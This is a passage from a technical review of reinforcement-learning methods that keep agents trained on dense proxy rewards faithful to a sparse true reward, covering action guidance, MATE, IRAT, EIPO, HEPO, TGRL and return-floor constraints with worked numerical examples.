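In the last task, the true reward is 1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss. The proxy gives 5 points for winning but 7 for each combat unit, so an agent can earn more by building units than by finishing the game. In one recorded game, an agent trained on the proxy had built barracks, workers and combat units but still hadn't won by game time 6,000. An agent trained with action guidance was about to win at game time 440.

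Long guidance can leave the true-reward policy behaving like the proxy-reward policy. In the production task, agents trained on the proxy harvested all the resources before making any combat units. The true-reward policy did the same after a long handover, but after a short handover with skipping it learned to harvest and produce units at the same time, which would leave it better defended against an early attack. Both behaviours scored almost the same, because the true reward depends on the number of units and not on how soon they appear. But the short handover failed on the hardest task, where the true-reward policy apparently needed more help to find wins. The proxy therefore influences which solution the true-reward policy finds, even though it isn't part of that policy's objective.

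### A controller trained on the true reward

In action guidance, a fixed schedule determines which policy acts. Yang, Meyer and de Nijs (2025), in *Using Assistance Rewards Without Introducing Bias*, instead train a controller to choose. Their system, MATE, has one policy for each proxy reward and one for the true reward, and all of them learn from every episode. The controller picks which policy acts at each step and learns only from the true reward. The deployed system includes the controller and all the policies, so a proxy-reward policy may still act after training, but only where the controller has learned to pick it.

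Choosing between policies can be much easier than choosing between actions. Suppose one policy guesses blindly in the maze, and another has learned the correct doors from a proxy reward. A controller that picks between them at random in each room takes the correct door with probability 0.625, so it leaves the maze about once in 110 episodes, compared with once in a million for blind guessing. If the proxy-reward policy has instead learned to walk in and out of the second room, the controller gains almost nothing from it.

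Yang and colleagues show that MATE converges to the best policy for the true reward when it uses Q-learning with a table of values. Because the true-reward policy is always one of the controller's options, a bad proxy can't exclude any behaviour. The result gives no upper bound on how long the system may take to find its first reward.

One test of MATE used a small StarCraft battle. The true reward was 1 for winning, and the proxy rewarded damage to the enemy but not survival. Agents trained on the proxy alone, or on the sum of the proxy and the true reward, won about half of their battles, while agents trained with MATE won nearly all of theirs.

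### Passing on a model of the world

A proxy learner can also pass on what it has learned about the environment without passing on its behaviour. Khanzada and Kwon (2025), in *Driving Beyond Privilege*, do this in a driving simulator. Their teacher trains on a dense reward that the simulator computes from details such as the car's lane position and the time to a possible collision. The student, which is the one they would deploy, trains only on a sparse reward for success, such as completing a route without a crash.

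The teacher and the student each learn a *world model*, a neural network that predicts how the situation will change after each action, and each uses its model's predictions to improve its policy. An extra term in the student's training pulls its world model towards the teacher's. The student does not copy the teacher's actions or its estimates of future reward.

A world model should carry over less of the proxy's bias than a policy would, because the way the environment responds to actions doesn't depend on the reward. A car, for example, responds to its steering wheel in the same way whatever the reward. Some bias can remain, because the teacher's model is likely to be most accurate in situations that the teacher visits often. A teacher that spent its whole training in the first two rooms of the maze would have learned little about the tenth.

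The student's success rate was about 23% higher in relative terms than the teacher's on lane-following routes that neither had trained on. On new overtaking routes it was up to 27 times as high, which implies that the teacher succeeded less than 4% of the time in that comparison. But the paper also gives a relative gain of only up to 40–60% on new overtaking routes over a set of baselines that includes the teacher, so the size of the improvement is unclear. The students also did better than learners trained from scratch on the sparse reward.

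### Why shared data calls for similar policies

Action guidance and MATE both train policies on episodes that other policies helped to produce. A learner has to reweight such data, and the more the policies differ, the less it can learn from each sample. Shitanda, Omura and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Policy Diversity in Ensemble Policy Gradient in Large-Scale Reinforcement Learning*, measure this loss with the *effective sample size*. It estimates how many samples from the learner's own policy would be as informative as the reweighted ones. If sample $i$ has weight $w_i$, then

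$$\text{effective sample size}=\frac{\big(\sum_i w_i\big)^2}{\sum_i w_i^2}$$

Suppose the policy that collected the data chose between two actions with probabilities 0.8 and 0.2, and the learner's probabilities are 0.2 and 0.8. The importance weights are then 0.25 and 4, and 1,000 samples are about as useful as 308 drawn from the learner's own policy. If the collecting policy's probabilities were 0.6 and 0.4 and the learner's were 0.4 and 0.6, the 1,000 samples would be about as useful as 857.

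Shitanda and colleagues prove that the weights differ from 1 by at most $\sqrt{2K}$ on average, where $K$ is the KL divergence of the collecting policy from the learner. They use this result to justify Coupled Policy Optimization, a method with one leader policy and several followers, each of which collects data in its own copies of a simulator. The leader learns from all the data, and a limit on KL divergence keeps each follower near the leader. Since this limit could also bunch the followers together, they earn a bonus for behaving differently enough that a classifier can tell them apart.

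On simulated robot tasks, such as handling objects with a robotic hand, the method learned faster and performed better by the end of training than the method it extends, which has no such limit and in which some followers drifted far from the leader. But every policy was learning the same task, so the experiments don't test whether the limit protects against a bad proxy.

A small KL divergence doesn't guarantee a large effective sample size, though. If the follower takes some action with probability 0.0001 and the leader takes it with probability 0.01, the divergence is below 0.01, but each sample of that action has a weight of 100, which halves the effective sample size.

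### A pull that changes direction

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Individual Reward Assisted Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, apply an explicit discrepancy constraint to both learners. Their method, IRAT, is for teams that have a sparse true reward for the whole team and a dense proxy reward for each member. Each member has a proxy-reward policy $\pi_P$, which chooses all the actions during training, and a true-reward policy $\pi_T$, which learns from the same episodes and is the one that acts after training. Leaving out some details, the two policies maximise

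$$\text{proxy objective}-\alpha\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_T\,\|\,\pi_P)\qquad\text{and}\qquad\text{true objective}-\beta\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_P\,\|\,\pi_T)$$

In one task, $\alpha$ rises from 0 to 1 over two million steps while $\beta$ falls from 1 to 0. At first the proxy-reward policy learns freely and the true-reward policy has to stay close to it, but by the end their roles are reversed.

The schedule matters because two policies that copy each other can drift towards an exploit together when neither has found any true reward. IRAT lets the true-reward policy follow the proxy-reward policy only while it has learned little itself. The true-reward policy must find some true reward before $\alpha$ becomes large. Otherwise it is still roughly a copy of the proxy-reward policy, and pulling the proxy-reward policy towards it changes nothing. Both penalties also put the reference policy first, so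 a learner can take actions the reference never takes.

IRAT also adjusts the size of each update to the proxy-reward policy, depending on the ratio $\sigma=\pi_P(a)/\pi_T(a)$ for the action taken. It uses the larger of two possible step sizes when the update would bring the two policies closer, and the smaller when it would move them apart. It also clips $\sigma$ to a range around 1, and this range narrows during training in most of the tasks.

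Clipping can block updates that would bring the two policies closer if the program applies the published formula to each sample separately, as is usual. Suppose the proxy-reward policy takes a poor action with probability 0.6, the true-reward policy takes it with probability 0.3, and the upper end of the clipping range is 1.5. Lowering the 0.6 would narrow the gap, but the ratio $\sigma$ is 2, which is outside the range, so the formula gives no update. Only the KL penalty then pulls the proxy-reward policy back.

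### Misleading proxies, football and a missing pull

Wang and colleagues tested IRAT with proxies of different quality. In the task with a helpful proxy, five predators chase two faster prey. A predator earns proxy reward for approaching and hitting prey, but the team earns true reward only when several predators hit the same one. Training on the proxy alone produced a fairly good policy, and IRAT improved on it.

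In another task, four agents look for two landmarks, and the team discovers a landmark only if at least two agents are there together. The proxy penalises each agent's distance from the nearest undiscovered landmark. Discovering one landmark increases the penalty, because the nearest undiscovered landmark is then farther away. The other methods found at most one landmark per episode, for a true reward of 10. IRAT scored higher, even though its proxy return fell late in training.

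A third proxy directly conflicted with the goal. Three agents had to reach a landmark at the same time, but the proxy penalised collisions, and the landmark was too small for them to reach together without colliding. IRAT earned far more true reward than any other method. The proxy still led the agents towards the landmark, so the true-reward policy had some successes to learn from.

The football experiment used a simulated five-a-side match, with a true reward of 1 per goal and proxy rewards for passing, shooting, keeping possession and staying onside. IRAT reached six goals per game within 5 million training steps, while the other methods needed at least 20 million. But a learner trained only on goals reached the same level by the end of the 50 million steps, so IRAT's main benefit here was speed. The learner trained only on the proxy rewards scored more than the goal-only learner early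 on, then began to score fewer goals after about 15 million steps. A single policy trained on the sum of the rewards also improved quickly at first, but finished below both IRAT and the goal-only learner.

Wang and colleagues tested which parts of IRAT matter by removing them one at a time in the predator task. Without the penalty that pulls the proxy-reward policy towards the true-reward policy, the two policies drifted apart and performance fell towards that of training on the proxy alone. Removing the penalty that pulls the true-reward policy towards the proxy-reward policy made little difference. This supports pulling the proxy-reward policy towards the true-reward policy, though the test used only the task with a helpful proxy. The opposite pull could matter more where the two policies differ more at the start.

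With IRAT, the designer doesn't have to choose a weight for adding the two rewards, but does have to set a schedule for each penalty. The penalty weights were at most 0.005 in the football experiment, compared with 1 in the predator task. IRAT also won nearly every battle in the StarCraft test by Yang and colleagues, so the test doesn't show whether a discrepancy constraint or a controller works better.

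### A limit instead of a schedule

IRAT's penalties change with the number of training steps, whatever the distance between the policies. Nazari and colleagues set a limit on the distance itself. Their student policy $\pi_S$ solves

$$\max_{\pi_S}\;J(\pi_S,R)\quad\text{subject to}\quad D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_{\mathrm{teacher}}\,\|\,\pi_S)\le\delta$$

The teacher stays fixed, and the designer deploys the student. A Lagrange multiplier sets the penalty. Nazari and colleagues prove that, under standard conditions, a student that starts close enough to a locally best solution will converge to it if the multiplier changes much more slowly than the policy.

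In one experiment, the teacher had learned a route through a grid with walls, and the student could jump over some of the walls for an extra penalty. Without a constraint, the student found a very different route, with a divergence of about 0.89 from the teacher. When divergence was limited to 0.3, it found a compromise at about 0.23. To protect the true reward, a designer could use the true-reward policy as the teacher and the proxy learner as the student, though Nazari and colleagues didn't test this.

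A few states where the policies disagree completely can dominate the total divergence. Nazari and colleagues therefore cap the penalty for any one state at a chosen percentile of the penalties. They tested this with a teacher that strongly preferred a zigzag route. The student walked straight to the goal with the cap at the 70th or 75th percentile, but followed two of the detours with the cap at the 95th.

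Capping the penalty helps if the teacher is wrong in a few places, but it removes the guarantee that the two policies earn similar returns. On a cliff road, for example, one turn can determine the whole return, and a capped penalty may let the student deviate from the teacher at that turn.

Nazari and colleagues also point out that a penalty whose weight shrinks to zero eventually imposes no limit. This suits IRAT's true-reward policy, which should end up optimizing only the true reward, but not a proxy learner that the designer intends to deploy, because nothing would then keep that learner faithful to the true objective.

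### Watch time and rare likes

Short-video recommendation reverses the usual arrangement, because the deployed policy learns from a dense reward and has to stay near policies trained on sparse ones. Cai, Xue and colleagues (2023), in *Two-Stage Constrained Actor-Critic for Short Video Recommendation*, developed the method for a large video app, and an earlier version appeared in *Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Short Video Recommendation*. The dense reward is watch time, which the app records for every video, and the sparse rewards are interactions such as likes, comments and shares. In a public dataset of 68 million views, users liked 1.61% of the videos and commented on 0.24%.

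Watch time isn't simply a proxy here, since the platform treats it as the main goal. But interactions are also signs of satisfaction, and the platform doesn't want to gain watch time by losing many of them. Cai and colleagues write the problem as

$$\max_\pi\;J(\pi,R_{\text{watch}})\quad\text{subject to}\quad J(\pi,R_i)\ge C_i\;\text{ for each type of interaction } i$$

They don't solve this problem directly. In the first stage, they train a separate policy $\pi_i$ for each type of interaction. In the second, they train the main policy to increase watch time while limiting its KL divergence from each $\pi_i$, with the main policy first. If $\lambda_i$ is the penalty weight for policy $\pi_i$ and $\Lambda$ is the sum of these weights, the best policy at each update is

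$$\pi^*(a\mid s)\;\propto\;e^{A(s,a)/\Lambda}\prod_i\pi_i(a\mid s)^{\lambda_i/\Lambda}$$

Here $A(s,a)$ is the *advantage* of a video, or how much more watch time it should lead to than the policy's average choice. With only one $\pi_i$, this is the formula for a proxy learner with a single reference policy. With several, the formula combines the references as a weighted geometric mean. A neural network then trains to match $\pi^*$.

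Suppose the policy for shares recommends three videos with probabilities 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and the policy for comments recommends them with probabilities 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6. With equal weights and no difference in watch time, the main policy's probabilities are 0.31, 0.38 and 0.31. The middle video becomes the most likely because neither policy gives it a probability as low as 0.1. Now suppose the first video has an advantage of 1 and the others have 0. With $\Lambda=1$, the first video's probability rises to 0.55. With $\Lambda=0.1$, it is almost 1, and the interaction policies have little effect.

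This approach needs interaction policies that are already good, and the app is well suited to training them. Comments are rare, but 68 million views still produced about 164,000 of them. A like or comment also comes straight after the video that prompted it. In the earlier version's live test, the interaction policy worked best with a discount factor of 0, which counts only the reward from the current video. In the maze, a policy trained on the true reward has neither as many rewarded examples nor such immediate feedback.

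### What the video experiments found

Cai and colleagues first estimated each policy's results by reweighting recorded data, with a cap on the weights.

| Method | Watch time | Likes per 100 views | Comments per 1,000 views | "Hate" responses per 10,000 views |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitating the existing recommendations | 12.85 | 1.23 | 3.23 | 2.30 |
| Weighted sum of the rewards | 13.07 | 1.39 | 3.63 | 2.95 |
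| Weighted sum, with each reward estimated separately | 13.00 | 1.37 | 3.41 | 2.11 |
| Two-stage method | 13.14 | 1.46 | 3.73 | 1.87 |

The weighted sum did worst on "hate", the rarest response. Predicting each reward with its own network reduced "hate" responses from 2.95 to 2.11, which suggests that watch time had masked the rare signal when one network predicted the total.

Watch time fell as the penalty got stronger. Less expectedly, interactions got worse when the penalty was too strong as well as when it was too weak. The example with three videos suggests that a policy pulled strongly towards several others isn't necessarily good at what any of them does.

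In a live test on the app, Cai and colleagues compared three policies with the existing ranking system over one day.

| Policy | Watch time | Shares | Downloads | Comments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum | +0.31% | −0.71% | +0.15% | −1.31% |
| Interactions only | +0.12% | +5.01% | +1.95% | −0.10% |
| Two-stage method | +0.38% | +3.38% | +1.73% | −0.62% |

Cai and colleagues count a change of 0.1% in watch time or 1% in interactions as statistically significant on this app. The two-stage method therefore kept most of the gain in shares from the interaction policy and roughly tripled its gain in watch time. The comparison with the weighted sum is less informative. The weighted sum's figures match those that the earlier version reports for an ordinary learner with a fixed weight on interactions, although Cai and colleagues present it as an established constrained method. A method that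 raised this weight whenever interactions fell might have done better.

The two-stage method doesn't do this either. The original problem required each type of interaction to stay above a floor $C_i$, but the algorithm doesn't use these floors, and its penalty weights are fixed and equal. The earlier version also used a fixed weight for its weighted-sum baseline, because the developers found it hard to choose the floor. So when comments fell by 0.62% in the live test, the method had no way to detect or correct the fall.

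## Requiring a minimum true return instead of similar behaviour

The two-stage video method limited the policy's behaviour without checking its results. A *return floor* instead requires the policy to earn at least a certain true return, without otherwise restricting its behaviour. In the earlier two-state example, a limit on action differences excluded the best policy because it acted so unlike the reference. A floor at the reference's return of 90.8 allows the best policy and excludes the one that never reaches the rewarding state.

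The designer has to decide how high to set the floor without knowing the best possible return in advance. A fixed number may be too low to have any effect or too high for any policy to reach, so several methods train a second policy and use its true return as the floor.

### Matching the true-reward policy

In Extrinsic-Intrinsic Policy Optimization (EIPO), Chen and colleagues require a combined policy $\pi_C$ to earn as much true reward as the best possible true-reward policy $\pi_T$:

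$$\max_{\pi_C}\;J(\pi_C,R+\tilde R)\quad\text{subject to}\quad J(\pi_C,R)=\max_{\pi_T}J(\pi_T,R)$$

No policy can earn more than the maximum on the right, so this is the highest possible floor. Any policy that reaches it is optimal for the true reward, and the proxy only helps to choose among such policies. In principle, this constraint protects the goal as well as potential-based shaping does, and it works with any form of proxy.

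Since the maximum is unknown, EIPO uses the return of a true-reward policy that is still learning. With a Lagrange multiplier $\alpha$, the problem becomes

$$\min_{\alpha\ge 0}\;\max_{\pi_C}\;\min_{\pi_T}\;J\big(\pi_C,(1+\alpha)R+\tilde R\big)-\alpha\,J(\pi_T,R)$$

The combined policy therefore trains on the proxy plus $1+\alpha$ times the true reward. The true-reward policy has to make the whole expression small, which it does by earning as much true reward as it can. The multiplier follows the usual rule, with the true-reward policy's return as the floor and a step size $\beta$:

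$$\alpha\leftarrow\alpha-\beta\,\big(J(\pi_C,R)-J(\pi_T,R)\big)$$

Suppose an agent can choose honest work, with a true reward of 1 and a proxy reward of 0.6, or an exploit, with a true reward of 0 and a proxy reward of 3. With $\alpha=0.5$, the combined policy receives 2.1 for honest work and 3 for the exploit, so it exploits. If the true-reward policy has learned to do honest work, the combined policy's true return is lower by 1, and a step size of 0.1 raises $\alpha$ by 0.1 per update. After ten updates, $\alpha$ is 1.5 and the combined policy receives 3.1 for honest work, so it switches. The two true returns are then equal, and $\alpha$ stops rising.

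### Taking turns

EIPO trains the two policies in alternation, while tracking the value of the expression that they respectively raise and lower:

1. The combined policy plays, and the true-reward policy trains on its episodes. This continues until an iteration fails to lower the value.
2. The true-reward policy plays, and the combined policy trains on its episodes. This continues until an iteration fails to raise the value.
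3. The program updates $\alpha$ and returns to step 1.

When Chen and colleagues swapped the roles after every iteration instead, performance dropped, perhaps because neither policy had enough time to train. The two policies also share part of a neural network, so training one could damage the other. To prevent this, the policy that is playing also trains on its own reward.

In step 1, the true-reward policy's learning signal is $\alpha$ times the true reward plus the discounted change in the combined policy's estimated value. The added term has the form of potential-based shaping and can guide the true-reward policy towards promising states before it finds any reward.

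Chen and colleagues first tested EIPO on a small map with a goal at the top and a corridor along the bottom. Markers in the corridor changed position every episode, so they kept producing novelty bonuses. An agent trained on the sum of the true reward and the novelty bonus did worse than one trained on the true reward alone, and EIPO did better than both. EIPO's $\alpha$ fell for about half a million steps, levelled off as the agent found the goal, and later rose. They interpret this as a shift from exploring to collecting reward. However, while neither policy earns any true reward, the exact difference between their true returns is zero and $\alpha$ should not move. The early fall must therefore come from occasional successes or from errors in the estimate.

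### Sixty-one Atari games

The main experiment used 61 Atari games and a popular novelty bonus called random network distillation. One network learns to predict the outputs of another whose random weights never change. The bonus is the size of the first network's prediction error, which is large in unfamiliar situations. The table gives average scores on two games where the bonus has opposite effects.

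| Training | Montezuma's Revenge | James Bond |
|---|---|---|
| True reward only | 0.2 | 13,416 |
| True reward plus bonus | 2,280 | 3,972 |
| True reward, rescaled, plus bonus | 2,500 | 13,474 |
| Rescaled sum with a shrinking bonus | 2,217 | 12,322 |
| Rescaled sum with a KL penalty but no floor | 0 | 14,996 |
| EIPO | 2,485 | 15,352 |

A learner needs the bonus to score in Montezuma's Revenge, but training on the plain sum loses most of the score in James Bond. EIPO does well on both games, but so does the rescaled sum. Because EIPO uses the same rescaling, these results provide little evidence about the effect of the constraint itself.

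The results across all the games are stronger evidence. If we pick one run of each method at random, EIPO beats training on the true reward alone 65% of the time, counting a tie as half a win. The plain sum beats it 49% of the time. EIPO also beats every other method in the table more than half the time, including the one with a shrinking bonus (59%). No single schedule would have suited all the games, because $\alpha$ rose during training in most but fell in some.

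The version with a KL penalty tests the effect of pulling the combined policy towards the true-reward policy without requiring a minimum true return. In Montezuma's Revenge, the true-reward policy had apparently learned nothing worth copying. Staying close to a weak policy isn't always so harmful. In Venture, training on the true reward alone scored 102, the version with the penalty scored 1,439 and EIPO scored 1,146.

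EIPO didn't always match the policy that sets its minimum return. On about a dozen games it averaged less than a learner trained only on the true reward, usually by less than 15%. On the 30 games where the plain bonus helped, EIPO's median score was 1.13 times that of the true-reward learner, compared with 1.22 times for the plain sum. EIPO's mean on those games was higher than the plain sum's, but Montezuma's Revenge dominates the mean because the calculation for that game divides by a score close to zero. On Adventure, no learner found any reward, so every method scored 0 and the minimum return didn't help.

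With a different novelty bonus, the gains were less consistent. In Kaboom, the screen flashes when the player dies, so dying earned a large bonus. EIPO reduced the damage there but still did poorly in Enduro, a racing game. Chen and colleagues attribute the Enduro result to EIPO's inability to turn the bonus off. It can't do so because the proxy always has a weight of 1 in the formula, and $\alpha$ can only make the true reward larger in comparison.

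### Doing at least as well as the proxy-reward policy

Heuristic-Enhanced Policy Optimization (HEPO), by Lee and colleagues, keeps EIPO's objective but takes the floor from a policy $\pi_P$ trained only on the proxy:

$$\max_{\pi_C}\;J(\pi_C,R+\tilde R)\quad\text{subject to}\quad J(\pi_C,R)\ge J(\pi_P,R)$$

Both policies collect episodes in every iteration and share them, so the method has no switching rule. The combined policy uses the reward $(1+\alpha)R+\tilde R$, and the proxy-reward policy uses $\tilde R$. The method then estimates the difference between their true returns and updates $\alpha$.

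Suppose $\alpha$ is 0.5, the combined policy has a true return of 0.30 and the proxy-reward policy has one of 0.42. With a step size of 1, the new multiplier is

$$0.5-1\times(0.30-0.42)=0.62$$

The weight on the true reward rises from 1.5 to 1.62. Lee and colleagues start $\alpha$ at 0 and use a much smaller step size of 0.01.

HEPO was tested on nine tasks from IsaacGym, a robot simulator, and 20 tasks in which two robotic hands handle objects. In 24 of the 29 tasks, the true reward is 1 for success and 0 otherwise. In the other five, which involve walking or flying, the true reward measures progress or accuracy and is already dense. The proxies were the benchmarks' own rewards, which experts had tuned carefully.

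HEPO was the only method that did better overall than training on the proxy alone, and a random HEPO run beat a random proxy-only run 62% of the time. Training on the sum of the two rewards did slightly worse than training on the proxy alone, and training on the true reward alone did worse still. EIPO did better than training on the true reward alone, but not better than training on the proxy alone. The same was true of HuRL, which adds the next step's proxy reward with a weight that changes during training.

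Potential-based shaping did no better than training on the true reward alone. Lee and colleagues conclude that its guarantee rarely holds in practice, but the guarantee doesn't cover learning speed. They also used the proxy reward itself as the potential. Some of the proxies penalise the robot's actions, and the standard theorem doesn't cover potentials that depend on actions.

### Rewards written by non-experts

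The benchmark proxies were already good, so Lee and colleagues also asked twelve graduate students to write proxy rewards for training a robot arm to open a cabinet. Each student trained a policy, watched videos of it, revised the reward and tried again. Some used HEPO during these revisions and others used ordinary training on the proxy, so that the rewards would not all suit one method. Lee and colleagues then used both methods to train policies on all twelve final rewards.

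On a scale where 0 is a random policy and 1 is a policy trained on the expert reward, HEPO averaged 0.94 and training on the proxy alone averaged 0.44. These averages leave out the best quarter and the worst quarter of the runs. HEPO was clearly better for nine of the twelve rewards. HuRL and potential-based shaping averaged 0.00. One student had weighted the penalty for large actions at 1 instead of the experts' 7.5. Two others had reversed a sign, so the arm earned reward for moving away from the cabinet.

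HEPO still did best with the proxy rewards that worked best on their own, with a correlation of 0.9 across the twelve rewards. It made poor proxies less harmful, but its results still depended heavily on the quality of the proxy.

### Which policy should set the floor

In the example with the exploit, the proxy-reward policy always exploits, so HEPO's floor is zero. With $\alpha$ at its starting value of 0, the combined policy gets 1.6 for honest work and 3 for the exploit, so it exploits too, and $\alpha$ never changes. EIPO corrects this once the true-reward policy has learned to do honest work, but until then its floor is also zero. In the maze, HEPO has the advantage over EIPO.

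| Task | True-reward policy | Proxy-reward policy | Useful floor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maze with a bonus for each correct door, robot can only go forward | Almost never leaves | Leaves reliably | HEPO's |
| Honest work or an exploit, both easy to try | Does honest work | Exploits | EIPO's |
| Same maze, but the robot can walk back and collect bonuses again | Almost never leaves | Walks in and out of the second room | Neither |

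A designer who didn't know which case applied could train all three policies and use the higher minimum true return, but this would require another learner and still wouldn't help in the last case.

To compare the two reference policies directly, Lee and colleagues gave HEPO a true-reward policy as its reference on three robot tasks. Performance dropped, sometimes below that of training on the proxy alone. Those proxies were carefully engineered, so the result is little evidence about misleading ones. HEPO also outscored EIPO in Montezuma's Revenge with the same novelty bonus, which has no direct connection to the score. A policy that seeks only novelty can still find keys and treasure, and so set a useful minimum true return.

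*CIM* (Zheng, Ma and Wang, 2022) avoids the second learner by raising the minimum true return as the agent's own true return improves. The weight on its novelty bonus is 1 divided by the multiplier, capped at 1, so a multiplier of 4 cuts the bonus to a quarter. Both the minimum and the agent's return start at zero, so the constraint has no effect until the agent finds its first reward.

*Intrinsic Reward Policy Optimization for Sparse-Reward Environments* (2026) uses the true return without requiring a minimum. Exploratory policies start from a base policy and take a few updates towards a higher proxy return. The method adjusts the base policy to maximise the true return that the exploratory policies get after these updates. Suppose a policy has one adjustable number, and the true return is highest at 0 and the proxy return at −2. If the exploratory updates cover half the distance to −2,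 the base policy should settle at 2, so that the updates end at 0. The method can therefore use a proxy that points in the wrong direction, as long as exploration finds some true reward to learn from.

### Deciding how much to trust a teacher

A dense proxy can also be a reward for agreeing with a teacher. Shenfeld, Hong and colleagues (2023), in *TGRL*, train a student on the true reward plus such a reward, and require it to earn at least as much true reward as a second learner that has no teacher. If $w$ is the initial weight on agreement and $\alpha$ is the multiplier, the teacher's effective weight is

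$$\frac{w}{1+\alpha}$$

Their experiments start with $w=3$ and $\alpha=9$, for a weight of 0.3. If the student falls behind the learner without a teacher and $\alpha$ rises to 14, the weight drops to 0.2. If the student is ahead, $\alpha$ falls and the teacher counts for more. (The published pseudocode has the wrong sign for this update, although the derivation has the right one.)

A student may have to act differently from even a perfect teacher if the teacher has information the student lacks. In one maze, a goal and a trap swap places at random. The teacher can see which is which, but the student has to touch a button to find out. The teacher never touches the button, so a student that only imitates it reaches the goal half the time. In a harder task, a robotic hand turns a pen using only its sense of touch, while the teacher also knows the pen's position. The student trained with TGRL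 succeeded 73% of the time, compared with 54% for imitation alone and 47% for training on the reward alone.

Shenfeld and colleagues also compare TGRL's return floor with a limit on behaviour. The limit comes from COSIL, which keeps the student at a chosen distance from the teacher. With the best of eight distances for each task, COSIL did about as well as TGRL on three of four tasks, but its average over all eight distances was much lower. The right distance varies with the task, whereas TGRL used the same settings throughout.

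The minimum return that TGRL requires depends on the learner without a teacher, just as EIPO's depends on the true-reward policy. Shenfeld and colleagues acknowledge that the constraint has no effect if that learner fails. In a lava maze, a learner trained on the reward alone never succeeded, but TGRL's student succeeded 65% of the time, even though its teacher succeeded only 40% of the time. Both of TGRL's learners train on all the episodes, so the one without a teacher can learn from the student's successes and raise the minimum. In a separate navigation task, TGRL did worse when each learner trained only on its own data.

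The same laboratory at MIT developed EIPO, HEPO and TGRL, so the comparison between EIPO and HEPO is not an independent test.

### Estimating a return from another policy's episodes

A return floor places no limit on how differently two policies may act. In practice, however, EIPO and HEPO estimate the difference in returns in ways that work best when the policies are similar. Both start from an exact identity:

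$$J(\pi_C,R)-J(\pi_T,R)=\mathbb{E}_{\pi_C}\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t A_T(s_t,a_t)\Big]$$

Here the advantage $A_T(s,a)$ is how much more true reward an action leads to than the true-reward policy's average choice. If the combined policy keeps taking actions with a positive advantage, its true return must be higher than the true-reward policy's.

The identity averages over the combined policy's episodes, but EIPO updates $\alpha$ using the true-reward policy's episodes. EIPO reweights each action by the ratio of the two policies' probabilities, which corrects for their different choices in a state but not for the different states they reach. If the combined policy finds a route that the true-reward policy never tries, the true-reward policy's episodes contain no information about the route's return. Chen and colleagues assume that the two policies are identical whenever the combined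 policy starts a round of training, and leave relaxing this assumption to future work.

EIPO also restricts the ratio to between 0.9 and 1.1 whenever this lowers the estimate. Suppose an episode is a single choice that earns 1 if it is right. The true-reward policy is right 20% of the time and the combined policy 80% of the time, so the combined policy is ahead by 0.6. The right choice has an advantage of 0.8 and the wrong one −0.2, and the estimate is

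$$0.2\times1.1\times0.8+0.8\times0.9\times(-0.2)=0.032$$

If the success rates are swapped, the estimate is −0.6, which is correct. So when the policies differ this much, $\alpha$ rises by the full amount if the combined policy is behind but barely falls if it is ahead. This favours the true reward and may partly explain why $\alpha$ rose in most of the Atari games.

HEPO applies the identity in both directions, so it needs no reweighting to update $\alpha$. It scores the combined policy's episodes with the proxy-reward policy's advantages, does the reverse for the proxy-reward policy's episodes, and averages the results. The advantages come from networks that predict each policy's future true reward. Lee and colleagues train these networks on all the episodes without correcting for which policy produced them, so each network learns a blend of the two policies' returns unless the policies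 act alike.

HEPO's policy updates reweight and clip the shared data, so neither policy learns much from episodes in which the other acted very differently. When Lee and colleagues let only one policy collect data at a time, as EIPO does, results got worse. They suspect that each batch then contained too few of the actions the other policy would take.

### When successes are rare

A designer could avoid these approximations by running both policies and counting their successes. Shenfeld and colleagues rejected this because it takes too many episodes, and it takes more when successes are rarer. Suppose two policies succeed in 30% and 42% of episodes. It takes about 126 episodes from each to make the difference twice its standard error, a common threshold for telling a real difference from chance. If the policies succeed in 1% and 2% of episodes, the same precision takes about 1,180 episodes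 from each. With only 50 from each, there is a 22% chance that neither policy succeeds, and $\alpha$ then doesn't change even though one policy succeeds twice as often as the other.

Averaging over several rounds helps, but it can hide a change. *Real-world Reinforcement Learning from Suboptimal Interventions* (2025), a paper on training physical robots, plots success rates as averages over ten episodes because the raw curves fluctuate heavily. Even such an average has a standard error of about 14 percentage points when the true rate is 30%. Lee and colleagues found that HEPO's estimates sometimes became extremely large, so they update $\alpha$ with the median of the last eight. When successes are very rare, however, a median also ignores the few batches that contain one, because those batches are outliers too.

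Noise can make an adjustable multiplier worse than a fixed one. *Posterior Inference in Latent Space for Scalable Constrained Black-box Optimization* (2025) compared the two on two search problems outside reinforcement learning. The fixed multiplier did clearly better on one problem and at least as well on the other, which the paper attributes to noisy estimates in the early rounds.

### A multiplier that overshoots

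Even with exact returns, the multiplier responds late because it adds up past shortfalls. In the HEPO example, if the combined policy stays 0.12 below the floor for ten rounds, $\alpha$ rises from 0.5 to 1.7. If the policy then moves to 0.02 above the floor, $\alpha$ takes 60 rounds to return to 0.5, and the proxy has less influence than it should during those rounds.

*Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods* (Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel, 2020) reduces this overshoot by adding two terms to the multiplier. One depends only on the current shortfall, so it becomes zero when the policy reaches the floor. The other depends on how fast the shortfall is changing, so the multiplier can adjust before the policy crosses the floor.

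The starting value and step size can matter too. *CSPO* (2026) reports that a standard learner with a multiplier becomes too cautious if the multiplier starts high, and violates its constraint for a long time if the multiplier starts low. Lee et al. and Shenfeld et al. found that the starting value made little difference in their own methods, though they checked this on only a few tasks.

The floor also moves, because the policy that sets it is still learning. Baelde (2026), in *Parametric Resonance in Primal-Dual Learning for Slowly Non-Stationary Constrained MDPs*, analyses a simplified linear model in which the required level rises and falls regularly, as an advertising budget might over a day. The ideal multiplier then rises and falls too, whatever the step size. If the multiplier learns much faster than the policy, it can swing further than the ideal value does. In three widely used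 code libraries, the multiplier's default step size is more than 100 times the policy's. In EIPO it is 50 times as large, though EIPO updates the multiplier less often. A learner's return usually rises and levels off instead of cycling, so the model applies only loosely to these methods. A smaller multiplier step size would reduce the swings and average out more of the noise, but it would leave the combined policy below the floor for longer.

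## Staying near a fixed reference policy when the true reward is never measured

A return floor requires a new estimate of the true return each time the multiplier changes, and sometimes nobody can provide that estimate during training. A hospital, for example, can't let a program learn from mistakes that harm patients. The designer then has no true-reward policy and no floor, but may have a policy that already behaves acceptably and can serve as a fixed reference, such as a model of how people drive or a standard rule for dosing insulin.

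### A proxy that works for ordinary behaviour

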